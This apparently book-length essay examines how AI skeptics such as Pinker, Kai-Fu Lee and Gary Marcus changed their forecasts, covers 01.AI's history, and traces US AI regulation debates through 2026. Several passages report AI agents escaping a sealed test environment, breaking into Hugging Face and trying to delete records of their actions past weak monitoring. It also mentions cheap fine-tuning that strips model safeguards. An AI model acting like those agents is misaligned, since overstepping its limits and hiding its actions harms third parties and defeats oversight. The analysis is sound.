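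Liability has a similar limit. It gives a company good reason to prevent damage it could afford to pay for, but a company can't lose more than it owns. A firm worth $100 billion therefore has no more to fear from a lawsuit over $10 trillion of damage than from one over $100 billion. Governments usually deal with such risks by inspecting or licensing the activity beforehand, as they do with nuclear power, or by requiring insurance.

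Pinker's complaint about wasted talent was more persuasive in 2022, when much of the work on AI safety was about machines that did not exist. Researchers now spend much of their time on existing systems, and the same work can address both everyday safety and fears of doom. For example, testing whether a programming agent will use a password it was not given helps protect a business from an ordinary security breach, and it also provides evidence about whether people could control a more capable machine.

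### His forecasts, and how much depends on them

Alexander accused Pinker of thinking, at each new version of GPT, that further progress was implausible. He traced this back to 2019, when GPT-2 was new, and cited Pinker's exchange with Aaronson and his Harvard Gazette interview as later examples. The accusation is too strong. In 2022 Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it" about whether each larger model would avoid the last one's blunders, and in 2023 he said that the models would improve. But he did underestimate, more than once, how far and how fast they would improve.

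| What Pinker said | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders found in the one before (2022) | Wrong about the published examples, although people kept finding new blunders |
| AI will bring "just better and better gadgets" (2022) | Undecided, but the leading models do many unrelated jobs, which is not what the word suggests |
| Doubted that language models would improve exponentially (February 2023) | Wrong by METR's measure: the length of task they can do kept doubling |
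| Blunders will become rarer but not disappear (February 2023) | Right |
| AI will "probably always" beat people at some challenges and not others (February 2023) | Right so far, though the list of challenges where people win has become shorter |

In the 2022 essay, Pinker also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could imitate such writing. He was describing the situation at the time, not making a forecast, but he attributed it to a deep flaw in the program, which had no way to represent what a person intends. Within a year people were using ChatGPT for both, and at least one lawyer had got into trouble for it. Either the flaw was less serious than Pinker thought, or customers cared less about it than he expected.

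His claim that intelligence does not bring a desire for power does not depend on any of these forecasts about when advanced AI will arrive. The main objection, that a machine might seek power as a means to some other goal, does not depend on them either.

His other reasons for calm are easier to challenge. People are safe from a machine that needs them to run its power stations, but each advance in AI and robotics reduces that need. Countermeasures take time, and AI has been improving much faster than legislatures usually work. Competition between companies also makes it harder to believe his 2018 argument that nobody clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would give it control without testing it first. Anthropic, for example, kept building more capable models after Hubinger said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

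## Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI and his warnings about AI

Lee is the only one of the four authors who later built large language models. He founded 01.AI in Beijing in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out. The company trained its own large models for almost two years, then turned to selling business software based on free models from other Chinese companies. Over the same period, Lee cut his forecast for AGI from many decades to about five years and began to warn that the biggest AI companies were neglecting safety.

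### The Yi models

Lee explained why he started 01.AI in a Stanford talk, *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (2025). Before ChatGPT, he had urged large Chinese technology companies to buy the thousand or more chips needed for serious language-model research. They held back because they saw an expensive technology with no obvious use, and his own investment firm could not afford it. After ChatGPT, he said, he "couldn't just stand on the sidelines investing". He also worried about China. Brent Crane's critical 2025 profile for The Wire China quotes him as saying that Chinese businesses and people would "fall way behind" if the rest of the world had generative AI and they did not.

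The companies' reluctance fit poorly with the argument of *AI Superpowers*. While promoting the book, Lee had said in WBUR's *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?* (2018) that AI was "past the era of research" and that implementation now mattered most. But ChatGPT came from companies that had funded research without knowing how they would earn the money back.

Investors valued 01.AI at more than $1 billion within eight months, according to Hetzner (2024) in *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming*. By January 2025 the company had raised $300 million from Alibaba and others.

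01.AI released its first Yi models in November 2023 with open weights. The larger one, Yi-34B, had 34 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, 01.AI reported a score of 76 percent for Yi-34B and about 69 percent for Meta's Llama 2, which had twice as many parameters. Lee later called Yi the best open model of its time. That claim was fair based on a few popular tests, which cover only part of what users want. Other companies released strong open models within weeks.

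01.AI then released a closed model, Yi-Large, in May 2024, and Lee said it was the best in China at the time. That month he was still telling Fortune that China was waiting for its "ChatGPT moment". In October 2024 a cheaper model, Yi-Lightning, ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The ranking was stronger evidence than an exam score because users wrote the questions and 01.AI could not see them in advance.

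### The dispute over Llama

Soon after 01.AI released Yi-34B, the developer Eric Hartford pointed out that it had the same architecture as Meta's Llama, with two components renamed. Some people took this to mean that Lee's company had copied an American model and hidden the fact.

A network's architecture is its plan, including how many layers it has and how they connect. Its weights are what it learns when a company trains it on trillions of words, and that training accounts for most of the cost. Many developers used Llama's architecture because it worked well and plenty of software already supported it. Copying Llama's weights would have been much more serious, because Yi would then have been largely Meta's work.

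01.AI said it had trained Yi from scratch. It called the renaming an oversight, apologized and changed the names back. The Wire China at first reported that Yi-34B was derived from Llama 2 and that 01.AI had apologized for not disclosing this, then withdrew both statements. According to its correction, the apology was for "parameter errors". 01.AI can still be criticized for not telling users whose design it had adopted, and the new names also made the model harder to use with software written for Llama.

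### Cheap training

Lee wanted 01.AI to spend far less than its American competitors. He told a Fortune conference in March 2024 that too many AI companies were run by researchers who cared only about making a great model, and that the "science fair phase needs to end". That December, in Sun's *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee* (2024), he said he did not let his researchers attempt overly ambitious AGI experiments.

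His engineers designed each model around the memory of the machines that would run it. They also stored results that the model would use again, so the chips did not have to recalculate them. Lee thought speed would matter even more as models began to reason at length before answering. If reasoning takes 20 times as long as a quick reply, a model that normally answers in 3 seconds will take a minute, while one that answers in 0.3 seconds will take 6 seconds.

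Lee said that training Yi-Lightning had cost about $3 million and used 2,000 chips. Altman had put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. The gap is partly real, but 01.AI also trained its model two years later, when the industry knew much more about how to train models cheaply. Figures like Lee's also usually leave out salaries and failed experiments.

### Why 01.AI stopped training large models

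DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released its V3 model at the end of December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. It reported that V3's final training run used about $5.6 million worth of computing, not counting earlier research. Both models performed close to the best American ones, and anyone could download them.

01.AI could also train a model for a few million dollars. Its main problem was that businesses could get an excellent model for free and pay only to run it, so 01.AI could charge for its own model only if it was clearly better. Staying clearly better would have been extremely expensive. Lee told his Stanford audience that Americans were heading for "trillion dollar training" and the Chinese for billion-dollar training, and that he saw no prospect of raising a billion. That was more than three times what 01.AI had raised from investors. The reward would also have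 been brief, since he had found that being "momentarily number one didn't really mean much".

Lee has given two versions of when he reached this conclusion. In Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026), which draws on an interview with Bloomberg, he attributed the change to the "DeepSeek moment" of 2025. At Stanford he presented it as his own foresight, from when 01.AI was still near the top. The dates partly support both versions. In the interview that Sun published in early December 2024, he said that 01.AI needed to concentrate on improving large models. Within a month, Alibaba announced a joint laboratory with 01.AI to develop models for Alibaba's business customers. The announcement came just after DeepSeek released V3 but before R1 made DeepSeek famous. Lee probably realized before most outsiders that the economics were turning against him, and DeepSeek's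 success then removed any remaining doubt.

In a June 2026 interview with the Chinese technology site Huxiu (Song, *对话李开复*, 2026), Lee called developing these models a war of resources that would end with a few survivors. He had asked himself how much money it would take to come first and how likely he was to succeed. His account fits Marcus's prediction that model makers would struggle to protect their profits, although Lee concluded that he should sell something else.

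### What the company sells now

01.AI adapts open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.AI's GLM, for large businesses. Lee's example for the business is Palantir, the American company that combines a client's scattered data and helps the client act on it. He calls the product "Boss AI" in The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*. It lets a chief executive ask questions about the company's data directly. The software runs on the client's own machines because many clients do not want to send their data elsewhere.

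A typical project begins with 01.AI's engineers moving into the client's offices. Lee avoids customer service chatbots and looks for work that affects a client's financial results, such as a shop's revenue or a mine's output. The client covers 01.AI's costs and pays much more if the project succeeds. Song reports that a joint venture with the Thai conglomerate Charoen Pokphand is trying to use AI to improve egg production. At the end of 2025 Lee said the company could handle only four or five customers at a time and would do well if half the projects succeeded.

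Lee said one attraction for Chinese executives was that, if a company records every meeting, AI can tell the boss who had the best ideas and who is "obstructing progress". He acknowledged that some Western executives would worry about eavesdropping. In his books, Lee had asked what powerful organizations will do with data on everyone, and the product raises that question on a small scale.

Song put 01.AI's orders at about 500 million yuan in 2025 and 1.5 billion yuan, a little over $200 million, by June 2026. Orders may not all become revenue, particularly when part of the payment depends on results. KrASIA's *01.AI targets 2027 IPO* reported that the company hoped to make a profit in 2026. About half of the business came from outside China, and Lee had ruled out the United States because buyers there distrust Chinese software.

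The Standard, citing Bloomberg, reported that Lee planned to list 01.AI in Hong Kong in 2027, after raising another round of funding and publishing the company's first annual results. Those results should show how many of the orders have turned into income. 01.AI has about 240 employees and is now much less prominent than some of the startups it once competed with. One of them, Moonshot, was close to a funding round in July 2026 that would value it at just over $30 billion, according to *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026).

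TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026) reported the last steps of the change. In September 2026, 01.AI closed the public service that let developers try its models. In October, it took hundreds of millions of yuan from state-backed investors in Hangzhou and agreed to put its headquarters there.

### From centuries to five years

In 2018 Lee put AGI "many decades, if not centuries" away. By December 2024 he expected it within a few years. Sun's summary of the interview gives Lee's forecast as seven years, or the end of 2031, but in the transcript Lee endorsed an estimate of around 2030, which he attributed to the research group Epoch AI and called "quite reliable". By his account, the reasoning was that AI would reach AGI after another improvement as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, probably with GPT-6 or GPT-7. This can help predict when an improvement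 of that size will come, but it does not show that the improvement would be enough for AGI.

In October 2025 he gave a similar date, this time with a definition. He said at Digital Bridge, a technology conference in Kazakhstan, that AI would be better than 90 percent of people at 90 percent of tasks in about five years, according to Kabar's *AI will surpass 90% of people in five years* (2025). Testing that prediction requires deciding which tasks to count. If they include plumbing and nursing, the prediction depends on robots, which Lee considers far less advanced than language models.

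None of the other three authors moved a predicted date by nearly as much. Lee had good reason to, because his calm in 2018 depended on breakthroughs that had not yet happened. By late 2026 language models had made large advances on all the breakthroughs he had listed in *AI Superpowers* and repeated in 2020, though Mitchell would say the models still lacked humanlike understanding.

Lee did not expect the advances to come from scaling alone. In the December 2024 interview, he said that scaling still worked but was becoming less efficient, partly because text was limited and chips in very large clusters spend so much time exchanging data. He said that going from one chip to two might give the power of 1.95 chips, but going from 100,000 to 200,000 might add very little. The faster improvement that METR found in OpenAI's models in 2026 suggests that companies got around these limits better than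 he expected, through better engineering or better methods.

### What he came to fear

At the conference in Kazakhstan, Lee said that the largest technology companies were racing so hard that they "really do not pay attention to the development of safe, controllable models". He thought this could cause a crisis large enough to sober the industry. He warned that criminals or other bad actors might get hold of a superintelligent model, or that someone might use one to control society, as in George Orwell's *1984*.

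His remedy was to make companies pay for the harm they cause, through lawsuits and through supervision like that of the financial industry. Credit card companies work hard to prevent fraud because they bear the losses. The comparison works well for scams and for social media, which he also criticized. But his remedy has the same weakness as Pinker's support for liability, since a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Lee's hope for a sobering crisis similarly assumes that people will be able to recover from the first big disaster.

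In *Jiang Changjian in Conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (Lee, 2026), Lee discussed Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI could escape human control. He recommended treating this as a safety engineering problem "instead of lingering in fear", and suggested making AI's decisions explainable and confining it to sandboxes. He had said earlier, in *I disagree with Elon Musk's "AI will destroy humanity"*, that talk of extinction had no basis in engineering. By 2026 he accepted that controlling AI was a real engineering problem, though he still seemed confident that engineers would solve it.

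He gave too little support for that confidence. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column published that October, describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and breached other systems. It also notes that the Chinese government warned in its own safety framework that AI might begin to accelerate its own development. Sandboxes are useful, but a capable agent may escape one, and engineers cannot yet explain most of what happens inside a large model.

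Lee also expects people to hand over much of their supervision to AI voluntarily. When someone in the Stanford audience asked whether AI might take over the role of human overseer, he answered, "Absolutely yes, but not very fast and not all at once." He gave the example of a Chinese trading fund he had invested in. He said engineers there build a single model that does everything else, including choosing the strategy and supervising the trades, which people do at most such funds. He thought regulation would keep people in charge of hospitals, banks and insurers.

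This resembles the gradual loss of control that Tegmark described before the Munk debate, except that Lee presented it mainly as a business trend. Lee relies on the law as a safeguard, but companies that save money by removing human supervisors will have a reason to lobby against laws that require human supervision.

### Work and human value

Lee's view of jobs changed much less than his view of AGI. In 2018 he already expected mass automation and recommended work that depends on human connection. He gave much the same advice in August 2026, when he launched his book *The AI Future Is Here* at Peking University. According to Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026), he had four suggestions for ordinary workers:

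1. Move to fields with little data, because AI will win wherever data are plentiful.
2. Choose open-ended work over closed work. An assembly line is the same every day, but a plumber meets a different problem in every house.
3. Consider physical work, because robots are much less capable than AI models.
4. Above all, choose work that depends on relationships, such as nursing, teaching or selling to major clients.

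The last suggestion depends on Lee's belief that people will not trust a machine with their children or their safety. That may be true of nurses, but it is less convincing for sales, where customers already buy many things without speaking to anyone. At Stanford he was more cautious and said the preference for people would probably last one or two generations. Even if he is right, caring jobs may not pay well if millions of former office workers compete for them. He told the students not to "obsess on the job issue" and mentioned a basic income and a three-day week as possibilities.

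He also told talented young people to develop the "right brain", his term for intuition and creativity, which he said AI lacks. He said AI could never have invented the iPhone, reusable rockets or ChatGPT. Two weeks after Beijing Daily's report, OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof that its agents had found. The proof makes it hard to maintain that AI has no creativity at all. Lee could answer that mathematics is a closed field, where a computer can check every step, while nobody could have checked in advance that people would want an iPhone. But if AGI arrives by about 2030, as he forecast, young people will have little time to rely on their advantage in creativity.

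| Subject | Around 2018 | 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI | "Many decades, if not centuries" | About 2030, by a looser definition |
| Danger from very capable AI | No engineering basis for talk of extinction | Misuse, social control and poorly tested models |
| Jobs | AI able to replace 40 to 50 percent in the United States within 15 years | People keep physical, open-ended and caring work |
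| China and the United States | China overtakes within a decade | China 6 to 12 months behind |
| Who gains | A few companies in both countries | American companies earn more, Chinese open models reach more people |

### His warnings and his business

Lee aimed his warning about the race at the world's largest technology companies, most of which are American. He had little to lose by giving it, because 01.AI had already stopped trying to build the most advanced models. A slower race would help his company, since the open models it uses would fall behind more slowly.

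He also described Chinese companies as if they were not part of the race. At Stanford he compared the leading American companies to geniuses competing for a Nobel Prize and the Chinese to a study group. The Chinese let others spend a trillion dollars on experiments, learn from the results and arrive 6 to 12 months later. This is a sensible way to save money, but it adds to the haste that Lee condemns, because a company that knows its rivals are a few months behind has a strong reason to hurry.

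In a November 2026 interview reported in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Lee said that market competition, not a government plan, explained China's open models. Chinese AI companies, he said, "are venture funded just like the American companies". His own company was a poor example, because 01.AI had announced its investment from Hangzhou's state-backed funds two weeks earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez also noted that investors with government ties had taken part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025. State money does not prove that officials ordered anyone to release open models, and Lee's commercial explanation is plausible.

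The warning could still be true despite these interests. Hubinger and Hinton, who had no stake in 01.AI, expressed greater alarm. Lee is most credible when he says things that do not help him, such as that the United States is "way ahead" on breakthroughs, or that Chinese businesses are unwilling to pay much for software. His views on open models warrant more caution because they changed when his products changed.

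### The case for open models

In December 2024, when 01.AI was still selling a closed model, Lee argued that most businesses should pay for one. In the interview that Sun published, he said that the best closed models performed better, that few companies had the expertise to adapt an open one, and that with free software "you get what you pay for". He guaranteed that a business using 01.AI's open model without help would get worse results than one that paid 01.AI for help with a closed model.

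By 2026 Lee's company built its products on free models, and in Capgemini's *Open vs. closed AI models* he called open source "unstoppable". Open models had improved enormously in the meantime, so he had a legitimate reason to change his mind. Under both his old argument and his new one, customers need to hire a company like 01.AI.

The first of Lee's three main arguments for open models is control. A company or country that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its data abroad, and can adapt the model to its language, laws and religion. Lee compares an open model to a frozen pizza that each country finishes with its own toppings. He estimates that the further training needed to adapt a model costs a few million dollars, compared with a few hundred million to train one from scratch.

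The second is access. He says Chinese models can cost a sixth to a tenth as much to use as American ones, which matters in countries where few people can afford an American subscription. The third is competition. Lee thinks the AI market will resemble the phone market, where Apple earns most of the profit but far more people use Android. If open models stay six to nine months behind the leaders, no company can dominate simply by reaching AGI first. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), treating open models as a global public good could also calm the trillion-dollar race and let American and Chinese companies cooperate on safety.

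Lee's cost figures are his own estimates, and his claim that Chinese models are 90 to 95 percent as capable as American ones has no clear meaning without a list of tasks. His general argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because his customers want to keep their data at home and an open model lets them do so.

### The safety objection

A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its closed model can fix the flaw or switch the model off. It can also watch for customers who are planning a cyberattack and close their accounts. Once it releases a model's weights, it can't do any of this for the copies that other people run.

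Lee's frozen pizza example shows why this is difficult to fix. The same kind of further training that teaches a model a country's laws can also teach it to stop refusing dangerous requests. In 2023 Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safeguards from one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200. In August 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks.

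Supporters of open models reply that criminals can also misuse closed ones, and that security experts need access to good models too. A delay of several months between the best closed models and the open ones gives those experts time to find and fix weaknesses first. This works reasonably well for software, which its makers can update, but much less well for biological weapons, because nobody can protect the world's population within six months.

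The delay that Lee finds reassuring also means that any dangerous ability in the best American models will reach everyone within about a year. Open models reduce one of the two dangers he described in Kazakhstan, because a government or company will find it harder to control society if others also have powerful AI. But they increase the other danger by making it easier for a terrorist to get hold of a powerful model. His plan to hold companies liable would not help much, since a court may be unable to identify who altered a downloaded model, and the original developer could reasonably deny responsibility for the changes.

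Governments could keep many of the benefits Lee describes without allowing companies to release every model. He said at Stanford that developing countries "don't demand the best", and the same is probably true of a business that wants to search its own records or a farm that wants more eggs. Before a company published the weights of its most capable models, regulators could require it to test whether they help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Less capable models would be exempt. 01.AI would then sometimes have to wait longer for a better model that it could adapt.

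## Skeptics and safety advocates in fights over AI regulation

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that OpenAI had meant to seal. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and some tried to delete the records of their actions. Marcus discussed the break-in on PBS on 31 August, in Brangham and Norris's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*. He agreed that the systems were getting "stronger and more powerful", but said they were "fundamentally not actually that smart" and did not understand instructions such as a ban on stealing credentials. One agent had recorded that its attack was "arguably unauthorized", and OpenAI's monitoring was too weak to catch it.

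Marcus wanted AI companies, like banks, to have to follow best practices that change over time. He also wanted them to face criminal liability if they ignored those practices and caused harm. Someone who expects AI to outsmart its developers within a few years would want much the same rules.

### Opposite fears, similar laws

| Measure | Why a capability skeptic may want it | Why someone who fears superintelligence may want it |
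|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Finds errors, bias and false advertising | Finds dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons |
| Incident reporting | Shows how often products fail | Gives early warning that people are losing control |
| Liability | Makes careless companies pay | Gives companies a reason to avoid large risks |
| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff expose exaggerated claims | Lets staff expose dangers their employer is hiding |
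| Limits on computing power | Little reason, since small models also do harm | Delays systems that nobody can control |
| Ban on superintelligence | Little reason to ban something so distant | Prevents the disaster itself |

In *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas compared researchers who work on present harms, such as bias, with those who work on keeping powerful AI under control. They traced many of the groups' quarrels to a disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control. But both groups supported many of the same policies and thought technology companies took responsibility too lightly.

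The agreement weakens over the details. Testers must decide what to look for, and a test for bias in hiring won't show whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Lawmakers must also decide when a law begins to apply. The review before mass release that Marcus proposed in 2023 would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were still in testing. A threshold based on computing power would cover a huge model before release but miss a chatbot trained with little computing power, even if it had 100 million users.

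### California's SB 1047

The first big test of the alliance was SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a cyberattack causing more than $500 million in damage.

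In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, based largely on anonymous accounts from the bill's supporters, Scott Alexander names three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement; the youth group Encode Justice; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that wanted a public computing cluster for academics. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, also backed the bill, mainly because its members feared that AI would copy their voices and take their jobs. Musk endorsed it too, and TIME's *AI Legislation Protects More Than Just People* quotes him calling it "a tough call".

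OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. *California's AI Act Vetoed*, in Communications of the ACM, says that opponents objected to regulating the development of models instead of their harmful uses, and that OpenAI thought Congress should handle national security risks. Anthropic came to support the bill after legislators accepted some of its suggestions.

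Those late changes dismayed Marcus. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he complained that the state could no longer sue a negligent company before a catastrophe, that the bill no longer created an agency to monitor compliance, and that developers no longer had to certify their testing under penalty of perjury. He also thought the bill was too narrow because it did little about disinformation, discrimination or deepfakes.

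Marcus supported the bill anyway, mostly as a deterrent. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, had told him that AI developers probably already had a legal duty to take reasonable care, but that a duty can't deter people who don't know about it. He also valued the bill's protection for whistleblowers. Above all, Marcus feared that if the bill failed, people would conclude that big technology companies always win and would stop trying.

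None of these reasons required him to think a catastrophe was likely. Yoshua Bengio, who did fear one, made a similar argument in Fortune, writing that companies should not "grade their own homework" and that nobody accepts this for medicines or aircraft (Bengio, 2024).

One of Marcus's readers thought that a skeptic should oppose the bill. The reader wrote that language models "can't do anything but model language", so a law against catastrophes would officially endorse the industry's hype. The reader also pointed out that a dangerous future model might cost less than $100 million. The first objection would be stronger if the bill had placed a heavy burden on harmless models. A company whose model was harmless would have had to do some testing and paperwork, but it would not have had to pay for a catastrophe.

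Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Wiener that his bill, SB 1047, focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored risks that AI had already shown. Skeptics often make this argument. Marcus quoted it with some sympathy but drew the opposite conclusion about the bill. Wiener replied that SB 1047 was one of many AI bills, and that he had supported others on matters such as deepfakes.

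The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Californians favored it by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, saying that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Alexander doubted that anyone held this view, since opponents had been demanding protection for small developers. He thought Newsom owed favors to technology investors, which is plausible but hard to prove.

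### The attempt to bar state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters, including Senator Ted Cruz and much of the technology industry, said that companies could not cope with fifty sets of rules. Marcus partly agreed. In his post on SB 1047 he had written that a "messy state-by-state patchwork" was one thing that really could stifle AI. But he wanted a federal law to replace the patchwork, and the House bill would have blocked the state laws without providing one.

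Opponents of the provision included attorneys general from both parties, Republican governors, child safety groups, musicians and AI safety organizations. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also argued against it. The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, and Zvi Mowshowitz tried to explain the lopsided margin in *AI #123*. Governors defending their states' powers and songwriters worried about imitation could oppose the provision without having any opinion about how intelligent AI would become.

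In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. States kept legislating, and in May 2026 Marcus and two coauthors complained in Fortune that the United States had 1,200 AI bills and no good test for any of them.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on a better law. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom opponents of SB 1047 had often cited, was one of the group's leaders. Wiener used the group's report to write a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

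SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement and special liability for catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while several industry associations opposed it.

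New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws include some of the measures that skeptics and safety advocates agree on, namely incident reporting and, in California, whistleblower protection. Companies must describe their testing but do not have to pass a test before release. The laws are much closer to what safety advocates wanted than to Marcus's full program, because a chatbot that invents a crime and attributes it to a real person would not normally count as a reportable incident. California legislators dealt with some everyday harms separately. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed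 a law that requires companies offering companion chatbots to prepare for users who talk about suicide.

### The statement against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did people with opposing politics, including Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

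A ban on superintelligence would affect real companies, even though a skeptic might think it harmless because nobody can build one. Officials could not wait for a superintelligence to appear before enforcing the ban. They would have to restrict the research or computing that might lead to one, long before anyone knew whether the skeptic was right.

Marcus came closest of the four authors to the statement's position, since his call for a boycott also sought restrictions until developers could make AI trustworthy. He would also restrict existing chatbots, which the statement did not cover. A ban on superintelligence would make little sense to Pinker or Mitchell, because Pinker considers the concept incoherent and Mitchell thought speculation about such machines was no basis for policy. Lee preferred liability and supervision.

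Marcus's condition could eventually lead him to disagree with safety advocates. If a company showed that its model followed instructions reliably, he would have much less reason to support restricting it. Safety advocates might still worry that a capable model was behaving well only during testing.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Early in Trump's second term, his officials treated fears about AI as exaggerated. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. It also reports that a new model later made officials reconsider. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for voluntary government testing of advanced models. Marcus (2026), in *The White House's shambolic AI policy*, called the order "genuinely a step in the right direction" but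 objected that companies could ignore the tests, which dealt mainly with cybersecurity.

Pressure for a law grew after the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, but the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was already before Congress. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), it would require companies to report any emergency shutdown within 15 days, and those that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. Marcus's skeptical reader had called the shutdown requirement in SB 1047 its "silliest provision".

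On 29 September Trump had lunch with the leaders of the largest AI companies. In *'We can't stifle it'*, Kinnard (2026) noted that the guests disagreed. Amodei and Musk had called for slower development, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played down the danger. All four, along with Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, signed an accord with Trump.

Under the accord described in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company would set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", but Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the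 Speaker of the House, promised no legislation.

That evening Marcus gave PBS another interview, titled *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (PBS News, 2026). On 5 October he told Fox Business that AI would cause deaths and that the White House's approach was insufficient, according to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026).

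Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, reached a similar judgment in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that the accord left companies free to decide how much oversight they would have. An outside auditor is better than none, but a company that chooses what the auditor examines can leave out the riskiest work without facing a fine under the accord.

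### The backlash against safety advocates

Coxon's resignation also set off a campaign against people who warn about AI. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) sorted them into nine lines of attack, including that safety advocates were a "doomer cult", that they belonged to the "woke left", and that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. All nine became much more common right after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or industry-funded political groups.

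Johnston shows who amplified these arguments, but not that anyone coordinated them. He found the accounts by searching for the narrative, and many people reacting to the same news could also have caused the sudden increase. Some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry. A few were on the left and distrusted AI companies, but they helped those companies' allies resist regulation by dismissing fears about safety as hype.

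The argument about liability is awkward for skeptics because Marcus, Pinker and Lee all favor making companies pay for harm. Marcus also wants inspections and licenses, but an opponent of regulation can quote only the part about lawsuits.

### Do warnings of doom serve the companies?

Critics on the left and right suspected that the executives who called for a slowdown in September had other motives. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) pointed out that the warnings came just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. The conservative columnist David Marcus made a similar charge in *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems* (Marcus, 2026), listing social media addiction and biased algorithms among the neglected problems. Other critics, including Vance, suspected that companies wanted rules that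 would crush smaller competitors. Gary Marcus had accused executives in 2024 of using talk of doom to advertise their products.

Alexander (2026) answered in October with *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, which cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half of the respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He mentioned Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and people such as Coxon who had probably given up millions of dollars by resigning. He also found a record of Amodei debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

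This is strong evidence that the fear did not begin as a marketing plan, and that many people who share it have nothing to sell. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, which placed its burdens on the largest developers, and that counts against the theory about competitors. But an executive can sincerely believe something and still choose when to say it. Lennard's main point was that, whatever the executives believed, talk of extinction was a convenient way to avoid dealing with harms that AI was already causing.

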